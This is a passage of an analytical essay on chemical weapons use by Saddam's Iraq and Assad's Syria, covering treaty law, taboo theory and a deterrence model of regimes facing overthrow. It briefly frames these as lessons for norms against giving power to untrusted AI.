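# Chemical weapons use by regimes fighting for survival: Iraq, Syria and the lessons for norms on untrusted AI

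## The ban on chemical weapons and what counts as a threat to a regime's survival

A chemical weapon is a munition or device that harms through the toxic effect of a chemical. Treaty law has banned their use in war since the 1920s, and most governments have kept to the ban. Iraq under Saddam Hussein broke it during its war with Iran, which ran from 1980 to 1988. Syria under Bashar al-Assad broke it in the civil war that began in 2011 and ended with Assad's flight in December 2024. At some point in each war, the government had good reason to think it was about to fall, and many people conclude that rulers respect a prohibition only until they are desperate. People have the same concern about AI. A government or company that expects to lose a contest might ignore any norm against giving real power to untrusted AI, meaning a system whose makers and users cannot show that it will act as they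 intend once it has that power.

### Four agents

Four chemicals recur in the two wars. Mustard, often called mustard gas, burns and blisters the skin, eyes and airways, usually some hours after contact. It injures far more people than it kills. In the First World War it killed only a few in every hundred injured soldiers, though many survivors lived with damaged lungs and eyes for decades. In June 1987, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Iranian town of Sardasht with mustard and possibly nerve agents. *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (Asadzade, 2024) reports 130 dead and 8,000 injured.

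Tabun and sarin are nerve agents, which disable the enzyme that switches off signals from nerves to muscles. The muscles cramp and then fail, and the victim suffocates, sometimes within minutes. Very small amounts kill, and sarin is the deadlier of the two. In March 1988, Saddam's forces attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, probably with both mustard and nerve agents. Asadzade puts the dead at about 5,000.

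Chlorine is an industrial chemical widely used to treat water. Inhaling a large amount damages the lungs until they fill with fluid. It is much less lethal than a nerve agent, and most people who can get away from it survive, but it killed 1,100 unprotected soldiers when Germany released it at Ypres in April 1915. Any government can hold chlorine for innocent reasons, which later made it a convenient weapon for Syria.

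### What the two treaties forbid

The Geneva Protocol came out of a May 1925 conference in Geneva on regulating the arms trade, where the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that an export ban would have left countries without a chemical industry no way to counter a neighbour that made its own gas. The delegates decided that restricting the trade was nearly pointless unless everyone also promised not to use gas, and they put that promise in a separate document of barely a page. The Protocol took effect in 1928, and 146 states were parties by April 2025.

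The promise covers only use in war, so a party may develop, make and store as much gas as it likes. It is also a contract in which the parties agree to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders explains that a party under gas attack may therefore respond with gas, and that a party is not bound toward an enemy outside the treaty, whether a state that never joined or an insurgent group. Many governments spelled out the right to retaliate in formal reservations when they joined. The treaty has no inspectors, and NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, describes it as a no-first-use agreement with voluntary compliance, which implicitly leaves out civil wars.

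The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which owes part of its momentum to the gas attacks of the Iran-Iraq War, has been in force since April 1997 and closes most of these gaps. Under *Article I*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations for using them. It must also destroy its stocks and production plants. A new party has 30 days to declare its holdings to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors then check the declaration and watch the destruction. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a student guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA), explains that the convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so any chemical intended for use as a weapon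 counts, whether or not it is listed. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb.

Inspectors can only check what a government declares or somebody finds. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026, more than a year and a half after Assad fell, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from stocks his government had never declared.

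The phrase "never under any circumstances" in the CWC rules out pleas of both retaliation and survival. The law on nuclear weapons is less clear about survival. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) notes that the court could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence with the survival of a state at stake. A desperate government could try to use this gap to justify a nuclear attack, but the CWC leaves no such gap for chemical weapons.

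According to the list of parties in FAS's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1925), Iran joined the Geneva Protocol in 1929 without reservations. Iraq joined in 1931 on two conditions: the promise held only towards other parties, and it lapsed towards any enemy that broke it first. Throughout the 1980s, Iraq was therefore bound not to use gas against Iran unless Iran used it first. It was still free to make and store gas, because the CWC did not yet exist. The Protocol's text did not clearly forbid Iraq to use gas on its own Kurdish citizens. Most governments and lawyers now treat the ban on use as customary law, binding on every state, but in 1988 it was still arguable whether that custom covered civil wars. In 1995 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal cited the world's reaction to Iraq's attacks on the Kurds as evidence that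 it had come to do so.

Syria joined the Protocol in 1968, and its only reservation concerned non-recognition of Israel. When the civil war began, it held its stockpile without breaking any treaty, and its enemies were insurgents, whom customary law protected but the Protocol's text did not. On 12 September 2013 Syria told the United Nations that it would apply the CWC provisionally, and two days later it deposited its accession, according to OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2013). The OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Syria’s accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force* (2013) records that the convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October. The sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, took place in August 2013, before Syria's accession, and therefore violated customary law. Syria's chlorine attacks from 2014 onwards violated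 a treaty it had joined, and took place when inspectors were already in the country.

### How gas became a special case

Law is only part of what restrains governments. The political scientist Tannenwald defines a norm as a standard of right or wrong for a given kind of actor, and a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition that people connect with danger and largely take for granted. A leader under a norm may consider breaking it and decide the consequences would be too serious, whereas a taboo normally keeps a leader from considering the option at all. Tannenwald adds that a taboo can exist in international society even if some countries have absorbed it less than others. The chemical weapons norm is the shared expectation, in law and in moral feeling, that no one uses chemical weapons. Whether it was ever a taboo in Baghdad or Damascus has to be established rather than assumed.

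High explosive has killed far more people than gas, often just as horribly. Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, attributes the special treatment of gas to a run of historical accidents. *Norms and Deterrence*, a 1996 book chapter by Price and Tannenwald, starts with the Hague conference of 1899, where delegates banned asphyxiating shells that nobody had yet developed, largely because they thought the ban would not matter much. After the First World War, the American and British chemical industries, which wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas services, which wanted to survive, wildly exaggerated what future gas attacks would do. This frightened the public into demanding a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute prohibition, although his expert subcommittee had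 unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The Washington treaty never entered into force, but the delegates at Geneva adopted its clause on gas in 1925.

Price argues that each ban drew its authority from the one before, which let diplomats believe they were only restating settled law. The conference records that Zanders uses suggest the legal basis was even weaker. In 1925 the conference's legal committee could not establish that international law prohibited gas, and the Italian delegate, General de Marinis, said outright that it contained no such rule. The Protocol's preamble nonetheless treats the prohibition as already declared by the civilised world.

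The ban then grew stronger largely through habit. In *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, from the American history programme BackStory, Price argues that the public never got used to pictures of gassed civilians as it did to pictures of bombed ones, and that each further decade without use made use harder to imagine. The change is visible in how states and politicians justified using gas. Germany described its gas in the First World War as no crueller than shellfire, and during the American debate on ratifying the Protocol, Senator David Reed argued that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Iraq made no such argument in the 1980s. It admitted nothing until the last year of its war with Iran, and then endorsed the general rule against chemical weapons while claiming a right to defend its territory.

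By 2013 foreign governments treated gas very differently from other weapons. Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line* that the Ghouta attack moved them to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties in Syria had not. That October, in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) argued that the outcry and the denials from both sides in Syria were strengthening the taboo. But he wrote before most of the Syrian attacks. *Restoring Restraint*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts more than 200 uses of chemical weapons since 2012, including uses outside Syria. Denials suggest that a government knows what others think of gas, but they are weak evidence that it agrees.

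The early bans on chemical weapons were promises among states that regarded themselves as civilised, and governments found it easier to use gas on people they considered uncivilised. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36 and argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In July 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, drew the same distinction from the other side when he told his critics that they lived "on a civilized continent", where things looked different. If the norm was always weaker outside Europe, Iraq's use of gas may have been less of a break with it than the phrase "breaking a taboo" implies.

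Tannenwald gives a similar account of nuclear weapons, except that the habit of non-use came before a legal ban rather than after it, as it had with gas. No nuclear-armed state has yet accepted a legal ban on use. In the 1950s senior American officials expected the bomb to become an ordinary weapon. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that its use would gain acceptance throughout the world. By the Gulf War of 1991, an American official dismissed the nuclear option by saying "We just don't do things like that." Tannenwald gives much of the credit for this outcome to a popular anti-nuclear movement and to states without nuclear weapons, who worked against the wishes of the American government.

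One objection is that the United States never had to choose between the nuclear taboo and its own survival. Price and Tannenwald concede that this may be true, but find it more interesting that American leaders once contemplated nuclear use over stakes far smaller than survival. That is a fair reply about how the taboo grew, but it doesn't show how strongly the taboo would restrain a government whose survival was at stake. Iraq and Syria are better evidence on that question than anything in the nuclear record.

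### Was gas ever worth using?

Sceptics explain restraint more simply, arguing that armies avoided gas because it didn't do them much good. Asadzade reports this as the prevailing view among researchers. Gas cannot destroy equipment, masks and protective clothing reduce its effect, and the weather can turn it against its user, as happened to the British at Loos in 1915. Armies have used it in more than a dozen conflicts, but it has rarely brought them a decisive gain. If the sceptics are right, few commanders wanted to use gas anyway, with or without a norm against it.

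Price and Tannenwald reject the claim that gas was militarily useless. They point out that military staffs judged it useful on many occasions, and they say it would have offered a clear advantage at Dunkirk, on D-Day and in the American assaults on Japanese-held islands. They add that the United States held back in the Pacific even though it had no retaliation to fear. They also suspect that the sceptics are inferring that gas was useless from the fact that nobody used it.

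Both positions can be partly right, because the usefulness of gas depends on the enemy. The sceptics' case is strongest when two modern armies have good protective equipment. It is weak for the people who faced Iraqi and Syrian gas, who included lightly equipped volunteers, insurgents and families in their homes. Asadzade accepts the general view but treats the Iran-Iraq War as an exception, arguing that gas helped force Iran to accept a ceasefire in 1988. If gas is useful against unprotected people, a regime losing to such an enemy has a reason beyond panic to use it, and a norm that holds in that position prevents attacks the regime would otherwise be tempted to make.

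### Desperation as a claim one can test

Existential military pressure is a military situation in which a regime's leaders have good reason to expect overthrow if the fighting continues on its present course. The term is narrower than "desperate", which is too loose to test because an observer could call a regime desperate for using gas and then explain the gas by the desperation. An observer can check for existential military pressure using four signs, none of which depends on knowing whether anyone used chemical weapons. Asadzade's history of the Iran-Iraq War contains an example of each.

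- The regime has lost territory. By 1982 Iran had recovered almost all the land that Iraq had seized, and in March 1986 it captured the al-Faw Peninsula, inside Iraq.
- The enemy's declared aim is overthrow. When Iraq proposed a ceasefire in June 1982, Iran refused and demanded Saddam's punishment, and its leaders vowed to fight on until his government collapsed.
- The regime is short of soldiers. Iran could send waves of volunteers that Iraq, for much of the war, could not match.
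- The capital or another vital city is in danger. From al-Faw, Iranian forces pushed towards Basra, Iraq's great southern city.

No single sign is enough to show that a regime's survival is threatened. Governments can lose border provinces without falling, and enemies can threaten to overthrow them without the means to do it. Several signs together are stronger evidence, and each needs a date because the danger can change during a war. Iraq, for example, was in danger in 1986 but was winning by the summer of 1988.

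The desperation thesis can then be stated as a testable claim that existential military pressure causes regimes to break norms they would otherwise keep. If the claim is true, a regime's first use of chemical weapons in a war should come after the signs of such pressure appear, and its use should decline once they fade, unless another cause has taken over. Among regimes that possess chemical weapons, those under this pressure should use them clearly more often than those that are not. Where internal records survive, they should show leaders citing the danger as a reason for using the weapons.

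The thesis also applies only to regimes that would otherwise keep the norm. It does not cover a regime that never took the norm seriously and held back only because it had no gas or no occasion to use it, since such a regime had no commitment for desperation to weaken. The thesis would be weaker if first use came while a regime was winning, or if most threatened regimes with chemical weapons left them in storage. Asadzade describes "sporadic and experimental" Iraqi use between 1980 and 1982, when, on his own account, Iraq held the advantage. If that dating is right, desperation may better explain how much gas Iraq used than why it first used any.

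## Why punishment deters less when a regime expects to fall

Governments that want to stop a regime from using gas usually threaten consequences that come later, such as sanctions, an arms embargo or years of isolation. A regime that falls first never faces them. A ruler who expects to fall may therefore worry about them less than a ruler who feels safe, even if the two dislike gas and value power equally.

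### The arithmetic of a threatened regime

Let survival in power be worth V to the ruler, and overthrow 0. The regime survives the war with probability p0 if it leaves its chemical weapons in storage, and with probability p1 if it uses them. S is the penalty for using them, in the same units as V, and only a surviving regime pays it. Without gas the ruler can expect p0V. With gas the ruler survives with probability p1 and then has V − S, so using gas pays if

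p1(V − S) > p0V

Dividing both sides by p1 and rearranging gives the range of penalties that are too small to deter:

S < V(1 − p0/p1)

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities for any real regime. Suppose a secure regime has a 90% chance of surviving without gas and a 95% chance with it. Then 1 − 0.90/0.95 is about 0.05, so a penalty above about 5% of V deters it. Now suppose a losing regime has a 30% chance without gas and a 45% chance with it. Then 1 − 0.30/0.45 is one third, so the penalty must exceed a third of V to deter it.

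There are two reasons for the gap. Gas adds three times as much to the losing regime's chance of survival, 15 percentage points against 5. The losing regime is also less than half as likely to survive to face the penalty, at 45% against 95%. The second reason would leave a gap even without the first. If gas gave the losing regime only the same 5 points, raising its chance of survival from 30% to 35%, deterring it would take a penalty of about 14% of V, nearly three times what deters the secure regime.

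| Regime | Chance of survival without gas (p0) | Chance with gas (p1) | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.90 | 0.95 | about 5% of V |
| Losing, gas helps a lot | 0.30 | 0.45 | about 33% of V |
| Losing, gas helps a little | 0.30 | 0.35 | about 14% of V |
| Losing, gas barely helps | 0.30 | 0.31 | about 3% of V |
| Losing, gas brings intervention | 0.30 | 0.25 | none |

As the fourth row shows, a regime close to collapse can still be easy to deter if gas would hardly change the outcome. Poor odds create a strong temptation only when gas would improve them substantially.

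A ruler will also discount a penalty that may never come. If the ruler thinks there is only a one in five chance that other governments will act, they must threaten a penalty five times as large to have the same effect. For the secure regime, that means a penalty of about 26% of V, which is severe but imaginable. For the losing regime, it means about 167% of V, which is more than survival is worth, so no penalty that falls only on survivors could deter it. A regime therefore has a motive to make its attacks deniable, because doubt about who was responsible makes a penalty less likely.

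The last row of the table shows a different kind of punishment, in which gas attacks would provoke foreign governments to intervene. Suppose this would cut the losing regime's chance of survival with gas from 45% to 25%. Its chance without gas is 30%, so a regime that now cares only about survival refrains even with S = 0.

Suppose an intervention would certainly bring the regime down, and that it follows a gas attack with probability r. The chance of survival with gas becomes p1(1 − r), and the regime refrains once r exceeds 1 − p0/p1, the same fraction as before. A risk of about one in twenty is enough to deter a secure regime, while a losing regime is deterred only by a risk of one in three, so desperation weakens this threat as well. Still, a ruler could plausibly believe there is a one in three chance of invasion, whereas it is hard to think of a trade sanction that would take away a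 third of what holding power is worth to a ruler.

This arithmetic would be the same for other weapons, and it could also describe a government tempted to give power to untrusted AI. It assumes that the regime acts as one person with accurate beliefs about the odds, that overthrow has a value of zero for everyone, and that the chemical weapons norm matters only as a penalty that outsiders impose. These are large assumptions, and research on leaders at war is relevant to all three.

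### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists say that leaders who take risks because they have little left to lose are "gambling for resurrection". *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analysed this as a problem between a head of state and the public they are supposed to serve. A leader who would lose office whether the war ends now or ends worse later has a reason to fight on in the hope of a recovery. The public suffers from the extra fighting, but it knows much less than the leader about how the war is going, so it can't easily tell a sensible decision to continue from a selfish one. Economists use the same phrase for nearly bankrupt banks that make wild loans, since the owners keep any winnings and somebody else covers most of the losses.

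Leaders differ in how much they stand to lose. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans, 2000) compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, and distinguished between leaders who stayed in power, those who only lost power, and those who also faced exile, prison or death. In mixed regimes, as Goemans describes them, several groups compete for power but much of the population has no access to it. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to face exile, prison or death after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one, so they had no reason to accept moderately bad peace terms and preferred to keep fighting. Wars with a losing mixed regime therefore lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides.

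This argument fits Iraq and Syria imperfectly. Saddam's Iraq and Assad's Syria were much closer to dictatorships than to mixed regimes, and Goemans expects dictators to withdraw from a war they are not winning, so that their enemies at home don't overthrow them. Iraq tried to withdraw in June 1982, but Iran rejected its ceasefire offer. A dictator whose enemy insists on overthrowing him cannot settle for a moderate defeat, so he is in much the same position as the leader of a losing mixed regime. Since Iraq couldn't get out of the war after that date, any gamble lay in how it chose to fight rather than in its staying in the war.

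What happens to leaders after they lose office depends heavily on how they lose it. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) used a later data set and found that only about 8% of leaders who lost office in a regular manner, such as an election, went on to exile, prison or death. Among leaders who lost office irregularly, typically in a coup, the figure was 80%. Goemans argues that the fate the German and Russian leaders expected after losing office explains why they kept fighting the First World War once they realised they were losing, and that their chance of losing office can't explain this alone. Saddam had local examples to consider. Soldiers killed Iraq's king in the coup of 1958, and in the coup of 1963 soldiers shot the prime minister who had replaced the monarchy.

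A ruler who can retire comfortably after losing power is easier to deter. Suppose the fallen ruler can live abroad on terms worth 40% of V, whether or not the regime used gas. The gap between surviving and falling shrinks to 60% of V, and the penalty needed to deter the losing regime falls from a third of V to a fifth. The effect is much bigger if the host country would hand over for trial a ruler who had used gas. Refraining is then worth 0.30V plus 0.70 × 0.40V, or 0.58V, while using gas is worth only 0.45V even if survivors face no penalty. The threat of a trial can therefore deter a ruler who expects to fall and has somewhere to go, but it does little to deter one who expects to die when the regime falls.

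Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, reach a similar conclusion about peace settlements. In their model, leaders are more willing to make concessions when the consequences of losing office are less harsh and when their hold on office depends less on the outcome of the dispute. They report that the theory successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime get involved in wars. This implies that promising a brutal ruler safety might prevent some crimes, but it would also let the ruler escape punishment for earlier ones.

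Researchers still disagree about whether democratic leaders or autocrats are more likely to lose office after a defeat. *War outcomes and leader tenure* argues that both sides have neglected whether people blame the leader for entering the war. *Peace at What Price?* argues that leaders whom others can credibly link to the decision to go to war are much more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win, and that they fight differently as a result. Prorok (2013) extends the argument to civil wars, where leaders whom both supporters and opponents hold responsible have an incentive to prolong a losing war. By this standard, Saddam and Assad were both at high risk of punishment, because Saddam had ordered the invasion of Iran in 1980 and Assad's security forces had fired on protesters in 2011.

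Most of this research concerns the decision to keep fighting, which, unlike using a banned weapon, breaks no prohibition. A gamble also doesn't always improve a regime's chances. *Desperate Measures* (2020) found that great powers that lost access to trade during a war tended towards riskier strategies, often attacks that widened the war, and that the wider wars frequently ended in defeat. This happened regardless of how much a country had depended on trade beforehand.

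Goemans recounts a small-scale example involving the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. In 1978, with the economy collapsing and part of the army in revolt, Amin sent troops into Tanzania after the rebels. Uganda's exiled former president, Milton Obote, called the invasion "a desperate measure" to save Amin from the results of plotting against his own army. Tanzania counterattacked and drove Amin from power the following year. In terms of the formula, Amin seems to have believed that p1 was higher than p0 when it was lower. Rulers act on their beliefs about the odds, and a frightened ruler surrounded by frightened officials may have poor information. A threat of intervention that would deter a well-informed regime might therefore fail against one that doesn't understand its own position.

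### Desperation and attacks on civilians

Attacks on civilians are closer to the case of gas, because law and moral feeling both forbid them and governments carry them out anyway. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) proposes two causes. The first is desperation. In a long war of attrition, where each side tries to wear the other down and losses are heavy, a government becomes anxious to win and to save the lives of its own troops. Attacking civilians lets it keep fighting with fewer losses and may force the enemy to give up. The second cause is that a government intends to seize and annex territory, which gives it a reason to get rid of inhabitants who might threaten its troops or rebel later.

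Downes tested these ideas on wars between states from 1816 to 2003, using a statistical analysis that considered several possible causes together. Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, describes a data set that Downes built for this research. It covers 100 wars between states from 1823 onwards, with low, medium and high estimates of civilian deaths. It also records whether there was evidence that a government had deliberately attacked civilians, through indiscriminate bombardment of cities, starvation blockades or sieges, massacres or forced relocation. Downes's analysis supported both desperation and the wish for territory as important causes of such attacks. He also examined Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which cut off food as well as arms, and found desperation a plausible explanation for it.

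The British case also shows how broadly Downes defines desperation. Britain was suffering terrible losses in a stalemate, but its government was not about to be overthrown. Downes mainly measures how long and bloody a war is, not whether it threatens a government's survival. If governments start starving civilians for that reason alone, a regime may also turn to gas well before its survival is in doubt. That would support the general idea that pressure erodes prohibitions, but count against the narrower claim that only a threat to the regime's survival does.

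Downes's *Restraint or Propellant?* found that democracies were significantly more likely than other governments to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants, and that they killed more civilians when fighting wars of attrition. One explanation is that voters punish leaders for losing soldiers, which makes leaders keener to shift the casualties onto others. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes contrasts these cases with the American-led wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, where democracies could beat a much weaker enemy quickly without deliberately attacking civilians. Downes doubts that they would show the same restraint against a stronger opponent. We can therefore infer little from a good record in easy wars about how strongly a government holds to a norm.

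These findings apply only partly to chemical weapons. The gas attacks in Iraq and Syria hit soldiers and insurgents as well as civilians, and a government can flatten a city with bombs without using gas. Downes studied only wars between states, which leaves out Syria's civil war and Iraq's campaign against its Kurds.

Evidence from civil wars points in the opposite direction. *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts* covers 60 governments and 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011. It argues that a weak army has less control over its soldiers, who may be desperate, and is worse at telling rebels from bystanders, while a strong army is better able to carry out a government's policy of killing civilians. Which effect is larger depends on how much political damage the killing would do to the government. Where that damage was low, stronger militaries killed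 more civilians. The formula gives the same result for gas. When S is close to zero, any military advantage makes gas worth using, even for a regime with a 90% chance of survival. Gas attacks by a regime in no danger might therefore show only that nobody was punishing it.

### When a forbidden choice becomes a tragic one

So far we have assumed that a ruler weighs the punishment for breaking the norm against the benefit. But a taboo normally keeps leaders from considering the option at all, so to explain how taboos fail, we have to explain why leaders start to consider it.

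Psychologists have studied this using the idea of sacred values, which are things people refuse to trade for money or convenience. In an experiment Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for an operation to save a child's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They disapproved of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who chose to save the child. Other participants read about an administrator who could save only one of two children, and they thought better of him for taking a long time. Participants found it shameful even to weigh a life against money, but they expected a decent person to struggle with the tragic choice between two lives.

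The political scientist Thomas Dolan applied this distinction to weapons in *Unthinkable and Tragic* (International Organization, 2013). If gas would merely save money or shorten a campaign, a leader who respects the taboo will refuse to discuss using it. But if gas would save something else the leader holds sacred, such as the lives of the country's soldiers or the nation itself, refusing to use it also means betraying a sacred value. The choice then feels tragic rather than forbidden, and the leader may use gas while still thinking it horrible.

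Dolan's case comes from May 1945, when American troops were suffering heavy losses on Okinawa and the army was preparing to invade Japan's main islands. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance. Franklin Roosevelt, who had died in April, had publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to Roosevelt and then to Harry Truman, held to that promise and blocked the proposal. On Dolan's account, the prospect of losing so many more American soldiers had turned an unthinkable option into one that a respected general could propose.

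Marshall's proposal shows that a careful officer serving a democratic government can propose using gas despite the norm, even when his country is winning. A single case can't show how often pressure has this effect, or whether the effect grows with the danger. The United States was in no danger of being overthrown, so it was far from existential military pressure. The proposal also failed, so it is evidence only about how leaders come to consider gas, which is one step toward using it.

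It's also unclear that Marshall experienced the choice as tragic. According to assistant secretary of war John McCloy's record of a meeting on 29 May, Marshall argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers, which American troops were already using. He sounds more like someone who doubted that gas deserved its special status than someone torn between two sacred values. He may have believed the argument, or it may have been a way of easing a painful decision, and the record of one meeting isn't enough to tell which.

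Leahy and Marshall both knew about the casualties and wanted to save American lives, yet they came to opposite conclusions, so the situation alone didn't determine the answer. It helped that Leahy was in a position to object and could point to a dead president's public promise. Saddam and Assad had far fewer officials who could safely say no to them, and a taboo that depends on somebody objecting may be weakest in the kind of regime most likely to be fighting for survival.

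### Three predictions

The calculating ruler and the ruler facing a tragic choice lead to largely the same expectations about Iraq and Syria, although the reasons differ.

We should expect first use to follow serious setbacks. A string of defeats lowers p0, so a penalty that falls only on regimes that survive carries less relative weight. Defeats also endanger whatever the ruler holds sacred. First use by an advancing regime would fit this explanation only if its leaders had private reasons to think the advance was about to collapse.

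A regime should stop using gas once it is no longer in danger of falling. In the table, for instance, a penalty of 15% of V deters the secure regime but not the losing one. This holds only if the regime still expects to be penalized for further use. A regime that has already suffered the sanctions and the disgrace, or has found that there weren't any, may have nothing further to lose from another attack. Continued use by a safe regime would therefore count against the claim that desperation sustains gas attacks, but desperation could still have started them.

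Under the formula, a regime should refrain from using gas, however desperate it is, if use would make its fall more likely (p1 lower than p0). This is why Iraq's restraint in the 1991 Gulf War matters so much. But restraint is harder to interpret than use. A regime might leave its gas in storage because it fears an invasion, because it thinks gas wouldn't work, or because its leaders still find the idea unthinkable. Telling these apart requires evidence of what the leaders believed would happen to them if they used it.

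## Iraq's first chemical attacks, 1981 to 1984

Iraq had been trying to make chemical weapons for almost ten years when it invaded Iran in September 1980. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, traced the effort to 1971 in its 2004 report. That year the general staff let army Chemical Corps officers try to make small quantities of mustard, tabun and tear gas near Baghdad. They failed, and in 1974 the intelligence service took over, using a supposedly civilian research foundation as cover. The foundation made only grams of agent, and the government closed it in 1978 for mismanagement, fraud and lack of results.

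According to the UN Security Council's *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006), which UN weapons inspectors prepared, Iraq began building four production plants in the desert near Samarra in 1975, including one for mustard and one for nerve agents. Work stopped when the foundation closed. The Survey Group attributes Iraq's early interest in chemical weapons to a perceived threat from Iran and Israel.

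None of this broke the Geneva Protocol, which banned only use, but it does show that Saddam's government wanted chemical weapons well before anything threatened its survival. Desperation can't explain why the government wanted them, though it may explain why Iraq spent so much more on them after 1980 and why it used the weapons once it had them.

### The failed quick victory

Saddam expected a short war with Iran. The Wilson Center article *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us* reports that he had five days in mind. General Ra'ad al-Hamdani, who served in the war as a staff officer and battalion commander, remembered a plan for four to six weeks. Woods, Murray and colleagues interviewed Hamdani and four other senior Iraqi officers for *Saddam's Generals* (2011), and also studied captured Iraqi records. According to their account, nine divisions drove into Iran along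 nine separate roads, some without maps, and stopped after about two weeks in places they could hardly defend. Iran rejected a ceasefire on 5 October. In December Saddam announced that his troops would switch to defending the Iranian land they held.

On 8 June 1981 Iraq's Ministry of Defence launched Project 922, an industrial programme to make mustard and the nerve agents tabun, sarin and VX. Construction began at the site near Samarra within months, and foreign firms did much of the work. The Survey Group thinks Iraq's failure to win the war quickly probably prompted the project. The UN inspectors go further and write that Iraq set it up when it "faced defeat" by Iran's much larger population.

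In June 1981 Iraq showed at most one of the four signs of existential military pressure, a shortage of soldiers against a country with about three times Iraq's population. Iraqi troops still held the Iranian port of Khorramshahr, and Iran had not yet won a major offensive. Woods and colleagues found that Saddam realised that summer, before his military advisers did, that the war was going badly, but that only the defeats of 1982 convinced him his regime was in mortal danger. Project 922, Iraq's chemical weapons programme, looks like the response of a government stuck in a long war of attrition, which is the broader kind of desperation that Downes linked to attacks on civilians.

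### The crisis of 1982

The danger became real in the spring of 1982. In April Saddam offered to withdraw from Iran if somebody would guarantee an end to the war, but nobody did. In May Iran recaptured Khorramshahr. In June Saddam called for a ceasefire and announced that Iraq was withdrawing from Iranian territory, supposedly to confront Israel, which had just invaded Lebanon. Iran's clerics and commanders refused. They decided to overthrow Saddam and carry their revolution into Iraq, and Ayatollah Khomeini declared that the path to Jerusalem ran through Karbala, an Iraqi city holy to Shia Muslims. Iranian infantry tried to capture Basra in a series of mass assaults from 13 July to 2 August, but failed.

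Woods and colleagues conclude that Iraqi incompetence came close to destroying the army and bringing down the state that year. Saddam had a corps commander, several division commanders and many junior officers shot. He spared one favourite, Tala al-Duri, by removing him from an armoured division three days before it collapsed in the July fighting, then ordered the execution of al-Duri's replacement. General Aladdin Makki, a corps chief of staff during the war, said that senior officers worried more about what Saddam might do than what the Iranians might. In 1981 the army's commander had forbidden subordinate officers to speak in Saddam's presence. A ruler whose officers are afraid to speak to him may not understand how much danger he is in until it is nearly too late.

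From May to August 1982 Iraq showed all four signs of existential military pressure. It had lost the territory it had taken, Iran had vowed to overthrow its government, it was short of men, and Basra was under attack. If fear of overthrow leads directly to the use of gas, Iraq would be expected to have used it in these months.

The pressure on Iraq then eased somewhat. Iran still aimed to remove Saddam and attacked repeatedly, but Woods and colleagues judge that Iraq fought considerably better from 1983 onwards. Iraq had more and better weapons than Iran, and Iranian infantry without tanks had little chance on the flat ground around Basra.

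| Period | The war | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 to May 1981 | Iraq invades, stalls and holds Iranian land | Output still small; Iran alleges a first attack in January 1981 |
| June 1981 to April 1982 | Iran starts to push Iraq back | Project 922 begins; Iraq makes its first tons of mustard |
| May to August 1982 | Iran retakes Khorramshahr and attacks towards Basra | Reports of tear gas during the year |
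| September 1982 to June 1983 | Iraq's defences hold | One American report of lethal use, in October 1982 |
| July to November 1983 | Iran attacks, mainly in the north | Mustard attacks, "almost daily" by November |
| February to March 1984 | Iran attacks through the southern marshes | Mustard and tabun |

### Tear gas, mustard and tabun

Iraq seems to have started with tear gas, which rarely kills. FAS's *Chemical Weapons Programs* and NTI both date Iraq's first use of it against Iranian troops to 1982. Governments disagreed at the time about whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas, and many used it on their own citizens. Iraq could therefore test a chemical in battle and see how other governments reacted, without clearly breaking the law.

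Iraq next used mustard agent, and NTI places the first attacks near Haj Umran during Val Fajr II, an Iranian offensive in 1983. *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (Battle, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, includes a State Department memorandum of 21 November 1983. According to an attached background cable, Iraq had reportedly used lethal chemical weapons against Iranian forces in July and August, and more recently against Kurdish insurgents. Three weeks before the memorandum, officials had told the secretary of state that they had further evidence of "almost daily" use.

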